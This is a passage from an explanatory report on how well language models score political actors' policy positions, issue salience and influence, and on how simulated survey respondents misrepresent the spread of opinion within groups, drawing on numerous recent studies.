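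The scales also differ. Chapel Hill's long-running environment question asks whether a party would put environmental protection ahead of economic growth, or the reverse. A party that supports cleaner rivers but would never sacrifice growth for them could score high with the models and low with the experts. A party's position was also the average of only the sentences about the issue, so two favourable sentences about the climate in a long manifesto could earn the same score as a detailed climate programme. Corti and Siraj measure attention to an issue separately for this reason.

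The prompt also included the names of the party and its parliamentary group, with an instruction not to use them. If the party's reputation influenced the models' scores anyway, it probably brought them closer to the experts', and the gap would be larger with the text alone. Corti and Siraj plan to repeat the test without the names.

An analyst who wants to predict what happens to a bill needs to know what each actor will push for in the negotiations, and what it would do if it got its way. The experts' scores are usually closer to this. Someone who studies election promises, or whether a government kept them, needs the stated position, and here an expert's knowledge of the party's record could even make the score less accurate.

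Stated positions are still useful in a forecast, since an actor that abandons a public commitment may lose members or voters. They may also be close to actual behaviour when the actor has to vote in public. The senators' tweets, for example, put them in nearly the same order as their votes did. But a consultation response often states an opening position in a negotiation. If a forest owners' association writes that it wants no payment by results, a score of 0 correctly reflects its letter, even if its negotiators would be content with 30. Subtracting an average offset of the kind Corti and Siraj found wouldn't fix this, because some associations exaggerate more than others.

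### When the text contains no answer

Benoit and colleagues' models often answered "NA", leaving 31 percent of scores blank on immigration and 6 percent on the environment. Like the experts' blanks, these are ambiguous. The pilot suggests that when the models read whole manifestos, they left many blanks because they failed to find the relevant text, but that when they worked from summaries, a blank usually meant the position was missing or unclear.

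The models differed in how they handled issues that a manifesto did not mention. GPT-4o's summaries tended to note the absence and then infer a position from the party's general ideology, while Claude's and Gemini's more often stopped after noting it. On decentralization, 1 percent of the scores from GPT-4o's summaries were blank, compared with 20 percent from Claude's. GPT-4o's extra answers don't seem to have helped. Scores from its summaries correlated with the experts' scores at 0.21 to 0.29, and those from Claude's at 0.41 to 0.50, though the comparison is rough because the two sets cover somewhat different parties.

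Le Mens and Gallego found some evidence that models decline to score texts when they should. GPT-4o scored 557 of 899 tweets and judged the rest to have no political content. About twenty people had rated each tweet, and they could also decline to place it. On average, 18.7 of them placed each tweet that GPT-4o scored, and 11.6 placed each tweet it skipped. So GPT-4o mostly skipped tweets that people also found hard to place, although more than half of the people still placed them. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored nearly every tweet.

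A prompt that permits too few answers can hide the fact that an actor's position fits none of them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes a prompt that asks whether a party's programme supports a proposal, such as banning pesticides to protect bees, and allows the answers "agree", "disagree" and "unknown". In *When Models Disagree* (2026), one prompt for sorting public comments on a proposed US regulation allows only "support" and "oppose". A trade association that accepts the rule but wants two more years to comply fits neither answer, and the data would not show that the model had to guess.

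Corti and Siraj, like Gara, keep blanks separate from zeros, but they score both neutral and opposing sentences as zero. Using blanks also requires each model to classify sentences as relevant or not. GPT-4o classified 4 percent of all sentences as being about the environment or climate, Claude 23 percent and Gemini 25 percent.

Some averages are therefore based on very little data. The models' scores differed most for Die PARTEI, a German satirical party, for which each model classed only one or two of 43 sentences as relevant. Scores that varied more between models also tended to be further from the experts' scores, but the link was modest. An analyst should keep the blanks and report how many sentences or scores each estimate uses.

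### Lobbies, firms and ministries

Parties publish manifestos because they compete for votes in elections. Other actors choose whether to publish anything, and most of their documents don't state policy positions. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) reports that a hand check of 200 PDFs from lobby groups found policy positions in only about a quarter of them. The others included product brochures and user manuals. The study leaves out individual companies because they rarely publish their own position papers and mostly rely on their associations. An association's paper is a poor substitute for a member's position when its members disagree.

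In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to search about 52,000 news articles and press releases for public stances by 836 large American companies on nine partisan issues between 2008 and 2025. When people read 200 of the stances the model had found, only 3.5 percent turned out not to be stances. Comparisons with other sources suggested that the model missed fewer than one in ten.

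But the search produced only 9,917 stances, 63 percent of them on climate change. The other eight issues averaged about one stance each for every two companies over 17 years. More than 98 percent of the climate stances were on the liberal side, so they hardly distinguish one company from another. Only 3 percent of all stances supported a policy by citing the company's own interests, which a negotiator would most want to know about.

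Companies that took more stances did not spend much more on lobbying or campaign donations. This suggests that public statements and lobbying serve different purposes. It doesn't show that companies lobby against what they say in public, since spending figures don't indicate which side a company lobbied for. Conway and colleagues conclude that most stances are contributions to a wider debate, made when an issue is in the news. A company's pledge to cut its emissions is therefore weak evidence about whether it would accept a particular clause in a climate bill.

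A response to a consultation on the bill itself is a much better source because it addresses the right question. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested whether a language model's scores of such responses match the organisations' own survey answers. In 2020, the European Commission asked for views on its plans to regulate AI, and 348 participants both wrote a text and answered survey questions about how much AI's risks concerned them. Qwen3.5 scored each text five times for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance given to being able to explain an AI system's decisions.

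The five runs agreed almost perfectly, at 0.994 or higher. But the scores correlated with the survey answers at only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explanations. The model's safety score for an organisation's letter was practically useless for predicting how concerned about safety the organisation had said it was.

Much of this failure may come from the questions. The prompt was about whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey was about how concerned the respondent was. Most participants who raise safety are worried about it to some degree, so measuring whether they mention it can't separate the mildly concerned from the alarmed. The study also measured concern about risks, and an organisation can be very concerned about a risk and still oppose a law against it. Benoit and colleagues' prompts followed the expert surveys much more closely, which is probably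 one reason for their better results.

The mismatch also varied by type of organisation. Compared with other participants, business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in their survey answers, by 1.00 on a standardized scale. Public authorities expressed less, by 0.70, though there were only 15 of them. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that businesses may stress risks to appear responsible, while authorities may avoid sounding alarmist, but the data cannot confirm either motive. The researchers collected the survey answers from the same public website as the texts, so the answers are not a record of private views either. Even so, an error that differs between businesses and authorities can change which of them appears to want stricter rules when both are placed on one scale.

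Ministries may be the hardest of these actors to score from documents. A ministry usually has to defend the government's agreed line in public, so a finance ministry that fought a subsidy in cabinet may publish a press release praising it. The model would read the press release correctly but still get the ministry's position wrong. Budget proposals and earlier drafts of the bill can help, if available. Otherwise, the analyst will probably learn more from someone who has negotiated with the ministry than from its publications.

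## Estimating how much actors care and how much influence they have

What political actors will agree on depends on how much they care about each issue as well as on their positions. Benoit and Laver, in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, illustrate this with an invented parliament in which any two of the parties A, B and C can form a coalition. The parties disagree about economic and social policy, and their positions stay the same while the importance they give each issue varies. If all three care equally about both issues, most theories predict a coalition of A and C. If B and C care mainly about the economy, on which they are close, they will probably govern together. If A cares mainly about the economy and B mainly about social policy, each can let the other have its way on the issue it cares less about.

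### Why salience is harder to score than position

A researcher can score a party's position on immigration without knowing its position on the environment, but salience is relative, so the score for one issue depends on which others are on the list. Suppose an analyst divides the concern of a forest owners' association among payments for forest services (0.5), hunting rules (0.3) and timber taxes (0.2). If the analyst then adds wildfire prevention at 0.2, the first three issues share the remaining 0.8 and their scores fall to 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16, although the association cares as much about payments as before.

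Adding issues does not change the order of the first three, so an analyst can add issues freely if only a ranking is needed. To get numerical weights, the analyst has to fix the list of issues first and use the same list for every actor.

Actors also seldom state their priorities. A manifesto usually makes clear whether a party wants more or less immigration, but not what it would give up to get it. Benoit and Laver suggest that this is partly deliberate, because a party whose supporters have different priorities may lose votes by choosing between them in public. Readers have to infer salience from how often an issue comes up, how strongly the party words its promises, and where those promises appear in the document. These clues can conflict, as when a party mentions an issue only once but in very strong terms.

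### Four ways to ask about salience

Benoit and Laver tested four prompts on 246 party manifestos from 21 countries. They gave a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, each manifesto in full because it had to weigh the issues against one another. They used the six issues from the earlier study of positions and added asteroid defence to check that the model kept to the text.

The first prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10 for each issue. The second asked for a ranking of the issues. The third asked for weights that summed to 1 across all the issues. The fourth asked which issue in each pair was more important and allowed no ties. Benoit and Laver turned those choices into weights with the Plackett-Luce model, which works like the Bradley-Terry model for pairs.

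The table shows how the results correlated with expert surveys. For the last column, Benoit and Laver also rescaled the experts' scores to sum to 1.

| Issue | Free scores | Ranking | Budget | Pairs | Budget for model and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic policy | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Social policy | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Environment | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
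| Immigration | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| European Union | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Decentralization | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

When the model scores salience freely, it can rate every issue as important. Economic policy averaged 9.5 out of 10 and social policy 9.4, leaving little room to tell parties apart. More than half of the free-score answers gave the same number to three or more issues, compared with about a fifth of the budgeted ones. Even so, the budget raised the average correlation for salience only from 0.43 to 0.48, while most of the correlations for positions were around 0.9.

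Pairwise choices did worst, although they had worked well for ranking senators. When an issue that should have a weight of 0.20 is chosen over one that should have 0.19, the choice counts the same as when 0.40 is chosen over 0.01. Seven issues also make only 21 pairs, too few to include many wins by the lower-weighted issue, so the choices for one manifesto contain little more than a ranking.

Benoit and Laver argue that the last column is the fairer comparison because the experts had also given free scores. However, only 72 manifestos had expert scores for all six issues, and the model may have done better on those. Rescaling also makes each issue's score depend on the others. If the model and the experts both give a far-right party a large share for immigration, both must give it smaller shares for the other issues, so agreement on immigration can also raise the correlation for economic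 policy.

The 0.63 is also provisional because Benoit and Laver's manuscript prints the same column of figures twice, first as the model's agreement with the experts and then as the agreement between the experts and hand-coded manifestos. The figures probably belong to the model, because its correlations for shorter and longer manifestos, reported separately, average close to them. If so, the manuscript has no figures to support its claim that hand-coding agrees with the experts about as well as the model does.

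### Why the results differ by issue

Immigration and the environment may be easier to estimate because some parties clearly make them central. On immigration, the model agreed with the experts significantly better for far-right parties than for other parties. Green parties don't explain the result for the environment, since the model and the experts both rated the issue as highly salient for nearly all green parties.

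The poor result for social policy may come partly from the prompt, which defined it as welfare, healthcare, education, equality and culture. The study of positions had used it for questions such as abortion and gay rights. A party with a long chapter on hospitals could therefore get a high score from the model and a low one from experts who were thinking about abortion. The model's scores for social policy also had almost no relation to the hand-coded ones (−0.07), which came from categories for social liberalism and conservatism.

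Both the model and the human coders gave economic and social policy a larger share than the experts did. Benoit and Laver argue that this is because manifestos routinely cover these subjects at length, whatever the party cares about most. If so, a better model would not close the gap, because chapter length is a poor guide to a party's priorities.

Corti and Siraj had a similar problem when they measured salience as the average relevance of every sentence in a manifesto. The rank correlation between their scores and the experts' was 0.45 for environmental protection and 0.04 for climate change, far below their results for positions. Averaging over a whole manifesto produces small numbers that differ little between parties. Corti and Siraj also note that the experts' question measured a somewhat different kind of importance.

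Benoit and Laver find that a model usually gives plausible answers when asked directly what a party cares about. They advise against asking this way because there is no source to check, as is also true of positions a model gives from memory.

### Salience on a single bill

To make a forecast, the analyst needs to know how much a bill matters to an actor compared with everything else the actor has to deal with, much of which will not be in any document about the bill. In *Module 3*, a set of teaching slides on collecting such data, Sprinz (2024) defines the scores for how much an actor cares by what the actor would do. An actor scoring 90 to 99 would drop whatever it was doing to deal with the issue. An actor scoring 50 to 60 would try to concentrate on the issue but leave it if a more important one came up. An actor scoring 10 to 20 rarely gives the issue attention.

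With this scale, the analyst doesn't have to list every competing issue, but whoever does the scoring still has to know what else is on the actor's agenda. An official who has worked with a ministry may know whether it sends its minister or a junior colleague to meetings about the bill. A model can't get this information from the ministry's consultation response, which may be long only because the ministry has a diligent forestry unit.

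Salience can also change without any news about the bill. Sprinz and Krott, in *Faster than politics*, prepared inputs on German forest payments in April 2025 but kept the salience scores from October 2022. They acknowledge that this leaves out the effect of outside events, such as growing demands of military defence. A finance ministry preoccupied with defence may give forests less attention, even if its officials' views on the payments haven't changed.

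### Ways to measure influence

Influence includes means that an actor does not use, so Sprinz's slides use the term "potential influence". Scorers judge each actor's relative bargaining power as if all the actors were fully motivated. Otherwise they may give a powerful ministry a lower influence score because it has little interest in the issue, and a forecast that also uses salience would count that lack of interest twice. The slides include an example from Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, the political scientist who developed the negotiation model they cover. In it, non-governmental organisations have a salience of 99 and an influence of 1, while the European Union has a salience of 90 and an influence of 87.

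The simplest way to measure influence is to list formal powers, such as who drafts the bill, who votes on it and who can veto it. These are usually public, so a model can look them up, but they can lapse. Sprinz and Krott dropped a possible EU veto over the German payments from their analysis because the European Commission had cleared the scheme from 2023. A list of formal powers also leaves out organisations that have none but can still affect the result. A small environmental group might supply expertise to a ministry and arguments to a party, and persuade a richer group to pay for a campaign.

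Researchers can also ask insiders which organisations are influential. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) did this for Swiss energy policy in *Lobbying Influence*, counting how often other organisations named each one. Insiders see much that never becomes public, but they may overrate an organisation that runs large advertising campaigns and underrate one that speaks privately to decision makers. *Unpacking reputational power*, a study of ten Swiss decision processes, examined why actors rate others as powerful. Its results were mostly reassuring about such ratings, though there were some signs of self-promotion or misperception.

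A third approach is to trace an actor's effect on the outcome. Researchers often approximate this by counting how many of the actor's demands end up in the law, which they call preference attainment. Oeri and colleagues compared organisations' consultation answers on 44 items with the bills that the Swiss parliament passed. This method avoids relying on anyone's opinion, but an organisation can get what it wanted because a stronger one wanted the same thing. An organisation can also score low after preventing something worse, as can a powerful one that chose not to intervene.

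These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In Oeri and colleagues' analysis of answers from 312 organisations, those with larger political budgets had more influence by their own account and by reputation, but were less likely to get the outcomes they preferred. Richer organisations may have asked for more difficult changes, so this doesn't show that money hurt their chances. A language model could look accurate against one of these benchmarks and inaccurate against another, so researchers should choose the benchmark before seeing the scores. Formal powers and reputation are closer to the definition of potential influence than preference attainment is.

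### Adding up the sources of influence

Sprinz and Krott score potential influence as the sum of four components: coercion, material and immaterial incentives, loyal information, and scientific information. The scheme builds on *Actor-centred power*, a 2014 article on forest governance that distinguishes coercion, incentives and "dominant information". Information is dominant when the recipient acts on it without checking it. Sprinz and Krott's two kinds of information seem to reflect two reasons for not checking, trust in an ally and trust in science.

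Their scores for the CDU/CSU, Germany's Christian Democrats, show how the scheme works. The party was in opposition in 2022 and about to lead a new government in April 2025. Its scores for loyal and scientific information, labelled L and S in the table, did not change.

| Component | In opposition, 2022 | Entering government, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Material and immaterial incentives | 0.1 | 2.0 |
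| Loyal information | L | L |
| Scientific information | S | S |
| Potential influence | 0.2 + L + S | 4.0 + L + S |

The party gained 1.9 points for coercion because it would be part of the parliamentary majority, and another 1.9 for incentives because the majority decides the federal budget. The Greens lost the same amounts as they left government. Three environmental groups, BUND, NABU and Greenpeace, fell from 1.0 to 0.1 on loyal information because Sprinz and Krott expected them to lose much of the direct access they had while the Greens ran the relevant ministries.

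A critic can check most of these changes, which is a clear advantage over a single score for "influence". The scheme also suggests that an analyst could use a language model better by asking about each component separately and requiring a source for each answer, such as a budget law or an advisory board's membership list. Loyal information would still be hard to document, because officials seldom record whose word they accept without checking.

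Choosing the numbers still takes a good deal of judgment. *An Actor-Interest-Power (AIP) governance indicator framework* (Chaiklang, Karthe and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the three original components a 1 or a 2, so totals run from 3 to 6. On that scale, a hypothetical actor that is strong on coercion and incentives but weak on information scores 5, and one that is weak on everything scores 3. With 2.0 for each strength and 0.1 for each weakness, as in the German case, they score 4.2 and 0.4.

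The same evidence therefore implies that the first actor is either 1.7 or 10.5 times as influential as the second. Chaiklang and colleagues intend their scores to show whether an actor can use a form of power, not how much of it the actor has. An analyst who needs ratios has to justify them separately, whether a person or a model assigned the scores.

### Could a model mistake fame for influence?

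There is very little evidence on how well language models score influence. No published study seems to have compared a model's scores with insiders' ratings of the same actors. Sprinz and Zolotov come closest. They collected estimates of influence, among other inputs, from both experts and models, but their published abstract compares only the resulting forecasts. Similar forecasts would not prove that the influence scores were right, because errors in different inputs can cancel out.

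A model may overrate the influence of actors that its training data mention often. For example, a campaign group that issues a press release every week generates far more text than a budget office that quietly blocks spending. No study appears to have tested this hypothesis for political influence, and a capable model might well discount publicity, since it has also learned what budget offices do.

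Research on other subjects makes the hypothesis plausible. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often people, products and other entities appeared in the training data of OLMo, a model whose complete training data are public. The model's judgments of popularity followed those counts more closely than popularity on Wikipedia, especially when it compared two entities at a time. The study measured popularity rather than influence, but its finding is a reason to be cautious about asking a model which of two lobbies is more powerful.

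Fame is some evidence of power. In *Beyond Formal Power*, Vesa, Malkamäki and colleagues (2025) studied 113 organisations involved in Finnish climate policy and counted the news articles that quoted or paraphrased each one. Organisations that many others named as partners appeared much more often. But among otherwise similar organisations that were named as partners equally often, political parties appeared about twelve times as often as companies, while ministries and other government bodies appeared about as often as companies. A model that relied on mentions to judge influence would probably overrate the parties and underrate the ministries that draft the bills.

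A test would need organisations whose fame and influence differ. Researchers could take fifty or more from one policy area, ask insiders to rate their influence, and count their mentions in a public training collection such as OLMo's. They would then ask the model for its own scores and estimate

M = a + bR + cF + ε

where M is the model's score, R is the insiders' rating, F is the logarithm of the number of mentions, and ε is error. If c is positive, the model gives more famous organisations higher scores than equally well-rated but obscure ones.

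The same data would allow a simpler check, adapted from *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), which examined how models compare facts such as the populations of two cities. The researchers would ask the model which of two organisations is more influential, then compare its accuracy on pairs where the more influential organisation is also the more famous with its accuracy on pairs where it is the less famous. A model that scored 90 percent on the first kind and 50 percent on the second would probably be relying on fame.

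Neither result would be conclusive, because insiders' ratings are imperfect. If famous organisations really are more powerful than insiders think, c could be positive even for a model that judges influence correctly. Insiders may also overrate famous organisations, and the test would then miss a bias they share with the model.

An experiment with invented organisations would avoid some of these problems. The descriptions would all give the same legal powers, budget and access to officials, and would differ only in the amount of press coverage. Coverage can itself bring influence, so some increase in the scores would be reasonable. To judge how much, the researchers could ask insiders to score the same descriptions, much as V-Dem's experts score hypothetical cases. If the model's scores rose more steeply with coverage than the insiders' did, the model would be giving publicity too much weight.

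## Simulating the members of a stakeholder group

Some stakeholders are populations, such as farmers, renters or a party's voters. These groups don't have a single position, but their views can limit what an association or a party leadership can agree to. Surveying them takes time and money, especially when the group is small and hard to reach, so an analyst may want to poll members simulated by a language model instead.

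### How a silicon sample is made

Researchers usually turn each respondent's record from a real survey into a persona prompt, for example a few sentences about a 43-year-old man who works full-time, lives in a Czech village and has little interest in politics. They then tally the model's answers as they would in an ordinary poll. If they have no individual records, they can invent people whose ages, regions and other traits match the known proportions of the group.

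Simulating group members is cheap. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to create 30 simulated versions of each of 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents. The 60,360 sets of answers cost about $604 when the model received the questions a few at a time. Putting all the questions in one prompt halved the cost without making the answers less accurate.

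The method comes from Argyle and colleagues (2023), who built personas for GPT-3 from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) explains that each persona included facts such as race, gender, age, ideology and party. Among other tasks, GPT-3 predicted each person's vote for president. According to the online review *AI-generated survey data*, the simulated and actual votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 in three elections.

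That was a strong result for an early model, but ideology and party alone are enough to predict most Americans' votes for president. In a harder test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven questions and had it supply the twelfth. The links between answers were about as strong in the simulation as in the survey, with an average difference of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. But *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) notes that this test did not check whether each simulated answer matched the real person's. Argyle and colleagues also did not show that the method works for less documented groups, or on questions where party is a poor predictor of people's answers.

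### Unequal accuracy across groups

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys with those of 60 groups of Americans. For each question, they measured how much of the model's distribution of answers would have to move, and how far, to match the group's. The answers of models tuned with human feedback were closest to those of wealthier, better-educated and liberal Americans. Telling a model which group to represent did not remove the gaps.

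Later work has found similar gaps. G. Elliott Morris and the polling company Verasight compared simulated answers with a real poll, in a study quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 percentage points, and estimates of Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump were off by as much as 15 points. Verasight sells access to human respondents, so it has an interest in such results. But in a Pew report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) also found that simulated polls were especially error-prone for Black adults and Republicans.

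Accuracy also depends on how often pollsters have asked about a subject. In one experiment that Morris, Leff and Enns describe in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval rating, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions. Questions about a single bill are usually new or low-profile. For example, few pollsters have ever asked forest owners whether the state should pay them for results.

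### What a country label adds

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested which parts of a persona make a simulation accurate. Wang used two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, to simulate the answers of 685 European Social Survey respondents from each of 30 countries to 42 questions. For each question, Wang correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones, then took the median correlation across questions.

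With only a person's gender, age and birth year in the prompt, the median correlation for Qwen was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone also gave 0.52. A full profile of 20 facts, including education, income and left-right placement, gave only 0.44.

Nearly all of the useful information came from the country's name, and the details of each person's life hardly helped Qwen predict that person's views. Within a country, the correlation between simulated and real respondents' answers was at most 0.028, compared with 0.210 for a simple regression on five demographic facts. Wang concludes that the model applies one assumption about a country to everyone in it.

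Even the simulated country averages were not very good. Wang also estimated each country's average from those of its neighbours, without a language model. This ranked the countries about as well as the simulation did and came much closer to the actual values, with a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the simulation. An analyst who needs the views of Slovak farmers might do better with a recent survey of Czech farmers than with a simulation.

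The way the prompt described the answer scale also affected the results. For most questions, Wang's prompt gave the scale only as numbers, such as 1 to 5. The simulation ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. Ten of these were among the 13 questions whose numbering ran opposite to the wording, for example with 1 meaning strong agreement. In a follow-up on 22 questions, naming both ends of the scale in words largely removed the problem.

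A study that used larger models on the same survey suggests that most of the problem remains, even though larger models should know more about each country and may use a persona's details better.

### Too little variation within a group

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt personas and rate its feelings toward social and political groups. The average ratings were similar to those in a real survey, but individual ratings varied less. The researchers also ran regressions to see how traits such as age relate to attitudes. According to the summary in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026), nearly half of the estimated relationships differed significantly from the human ones, and the sign flipped about a third of the time. An analyst could therefore get the average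 attitude right and still conclude that older people are warmer toward a group when they are cooler.

A newer model has the same problem. Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave moderately accurate averages for Singaporeans but understated how much people differ and distorted how their opinions relate to one another.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, looked more closely at where the variation goes. They simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Each persona had 31 facts, 21 of which described the person's values, such as how much they care about nature. The researchers then divided the variation in the answers to 15 other questions into two parts:

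Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | x]) + E[Var(Y | x)]

Here Y is an answer and x is a profile. The first term on the right is the variation between the average answers of different profiles. The second is the variation among people who share a profile. The table gives both as percentages of the total variation among the human respondents.

| Source of answers | Between profiles | Within profiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
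| Human respondents | 19.2 | 80.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7 | 25.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.8 | 14.7 | 61.5 |

Most of the disagreement among real people is between people with similar profiles. The models reproduced less than a third of this disagreement and greatly exaggerated the differences between profiles. Gemini's overall spread is fairly close to the human one because these two errors partly cancel, so an analyst who compared only the overall spread might think the simulation was realistic. Running the same persona again did not help much because the answers changed too little between runs.

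Gemini's simulated answers correlated with the real respondents' answers at 0.28, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26. A regression that used the same 31 facts reached 0.44, though it had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers to the same questions.

Li and colleagues offer a possible reason for the narrowing. Suppose 60 percent of a group supports a policy, and a model has to guess a member's view knowing nothing else about them. If it guesses "support" 60 percent of the time, it will be right in 52 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60 percent if it always guesses "support". Training that rewards correct guesses would therefore teach it to attribute the majority's view to every member.

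This explanation probably fits the later stages of training better than the first. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and it does best when its probabilities match the real proportions, so training does not reward ignoring the minority. A model may therefore be able to estimate fairly well how a group divides but fail to reproduce the division when it simulates the members one at a time.

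Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, found that simulated panels can omit answers that many real people give. The study gave panels of up to 500 simulated people questions that allow several answers. On a German question about the most important political issues, two of three models produced no respondent who named immigration, although 23 percent of real Germans did. On an American question about recent life events, two of five models produced no respondent who had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1 percent of real respondents.

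Doudkin also asked the models directly, without personas, what share of the population would choose each option. This was more accurate than the simulated panel in all nine comparisons, with an average error of 6.27 percentage points against 12.39. But for three narrower demographic groups with no published results, neither method did better than repeating the national figures. An analyst who only wants the overall shares should therefore ask for them directly, but has little reason to trust the answer for a group that nobody has polled.

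### When the average hides a split

The loss of variation matters most when a group's members have to act together. Suppose a forest owners' association can endorse a deal only if two-thirds of its members support it, and each member supports any deal within 20 points of their own position. The table shows invented positions on the earlier scale from 0 (payment only for actions) to 100 (payment only for results).

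| Position | Real members | Simulated members |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 0% |
| 30 | 15% | 10% |
| 50 | 10% | 80% |
| 70 | 15% | 10% |
| 90 | 30% | 0% |
| Mean position | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 33 | 9 |
| Support for a deal at 50 | 40% | 100% |

The simulation gets the mean exactly right, but all of its members support a deal at 50, while only 40 percent of the real members do. The real association can't endorse any deal, since even the most popular ones, at 30 and 70, get only 55 percent support. An analyst who relied on the simulation would expect a united association to campaign for the compromise. The real association might instead stay neutral or break up, and the government might have to negotiate with each side separately.

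### Flattened and exaggerated groups

Angelina Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) prompted four models to answer as a person with a specified identity, such as a race or gender, and compared their answers with those of 3,200 human participants across 16 identities. The models' answers varied less within each group than people's answers did. They were also sometimes closer to what outsiders think members of a group would say than to what the members themselves said. This may be partly because online text seldom records who wrote it, so models learn about a group partly from other people's descriptions of it.

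A model can understate the variation within a group while exaggerating how much the group differs from others. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on two surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. They measured how much of the variation in people's answers a single trait explains. Americans' political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks in the real survey answers, but up to about 67 percent in the simulated ones. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

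Suchecki and Florès show how this can happen. In Gemini's answers to a question about reducing income differences, how much the person valued equal treatment accounted for 48 percent of the variation that the profile explained. Among real people it accounted for 14 percent, and their country mattered more. The model seems to give too much weight to the fact in the profile that sounds most like the question.

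The simulation could show an analyst a split that does not exist. If the personas include how much forest each member owns, a model might treat the size of the holding as decisive and divide a fairly united association into large and small owners. Chen and colleagues tested models on a similar task, identifying the group most favourable to something. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large and picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases.

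Suchecki and Florès are more optimistic and recommend synthetic respondents for comparing broad segments of a population. Florès founded a company that sells such samples, though the study was independent of it. However, their own table shows that both models inflated the differences between profiles. A simulation may put some groups in the right order, but researchers need to check against real respondents whether a gap exists and how large it is.

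### Right totals, wrong people

A simulation can match a real survey on every question and still get wrong which views people hold together. Suppose half of all farmers want both higher subsidies and stricter environmental rules, and the other half want neither. A simulation that sets each answer by a separate coin toss will get both totals right, at 50 percent, but half of its farmers will want one policy without the other, which no real farmer does. This matters when negotiators consider a package deal. If they offer subsidies in exchange for stricter rules, half of the simulated farmers would have to weigh a part they want against a part they don't, while real farmers would want either both parts or neither.

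Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a way to detect whether a simulation leaves out some kinds of people. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measure the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one. They take the distance that 95 percent of real people fall within and divide it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours. A score of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would. Higher scores mean it leaves some kinds of people out.

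| Source of simulated respondents | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model of pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The second row shows the coin-toss method with the correct proportions for every question, and all six models did worse. Larger models and longer reasoning sometimes closed that gap, but no setting that Kumagae and Kaneko tried beat the statistical model in the last row. Both statistical methods used the real respondents' answers, so they require a survey, but an analyst who has one can create more realistic synthetic respondents from it without a language model.

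### Where simulation does better

Simulations have done reasonably well in some elections. Neruda and colleagues had four OpenAI models estimate how each of 3,880 Czechs would vote in the 2021 parliamentary election, using ten facts about each person. They split each simulated vote among several parties according to the model's probabilities, which keeps some of the uncertainty that a single answer would lose. The totals came close to the official results, but the models could have learned those results from their training data, which extend to at least October 2023.

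The 2026 US Senate elections were a fairer test because nobody knew the outcome in advance. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties in 14 races by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. The simulations were only somewhat less accurate, so they could be useful in a race that nobody has polled. However, much of their accuracy may come from how predictable partisan voting is, and the views of a group's members on a forestry scheme are unlikely to be as predictable.

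Market researchers report good results too. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which a model wrote its reactions in words and software converted them to ratings on a scale. Its rankings of how much people wanted to buy the products were about 90 percent as reliable as rankings from asking people twice. Wang cites another study in which GPT-4 predicted treatment effects in 70 American survey experiments, such as whether reading a certain message changes people's views. An analyst might similarly use a simulation to choose which arguments to test on real members.

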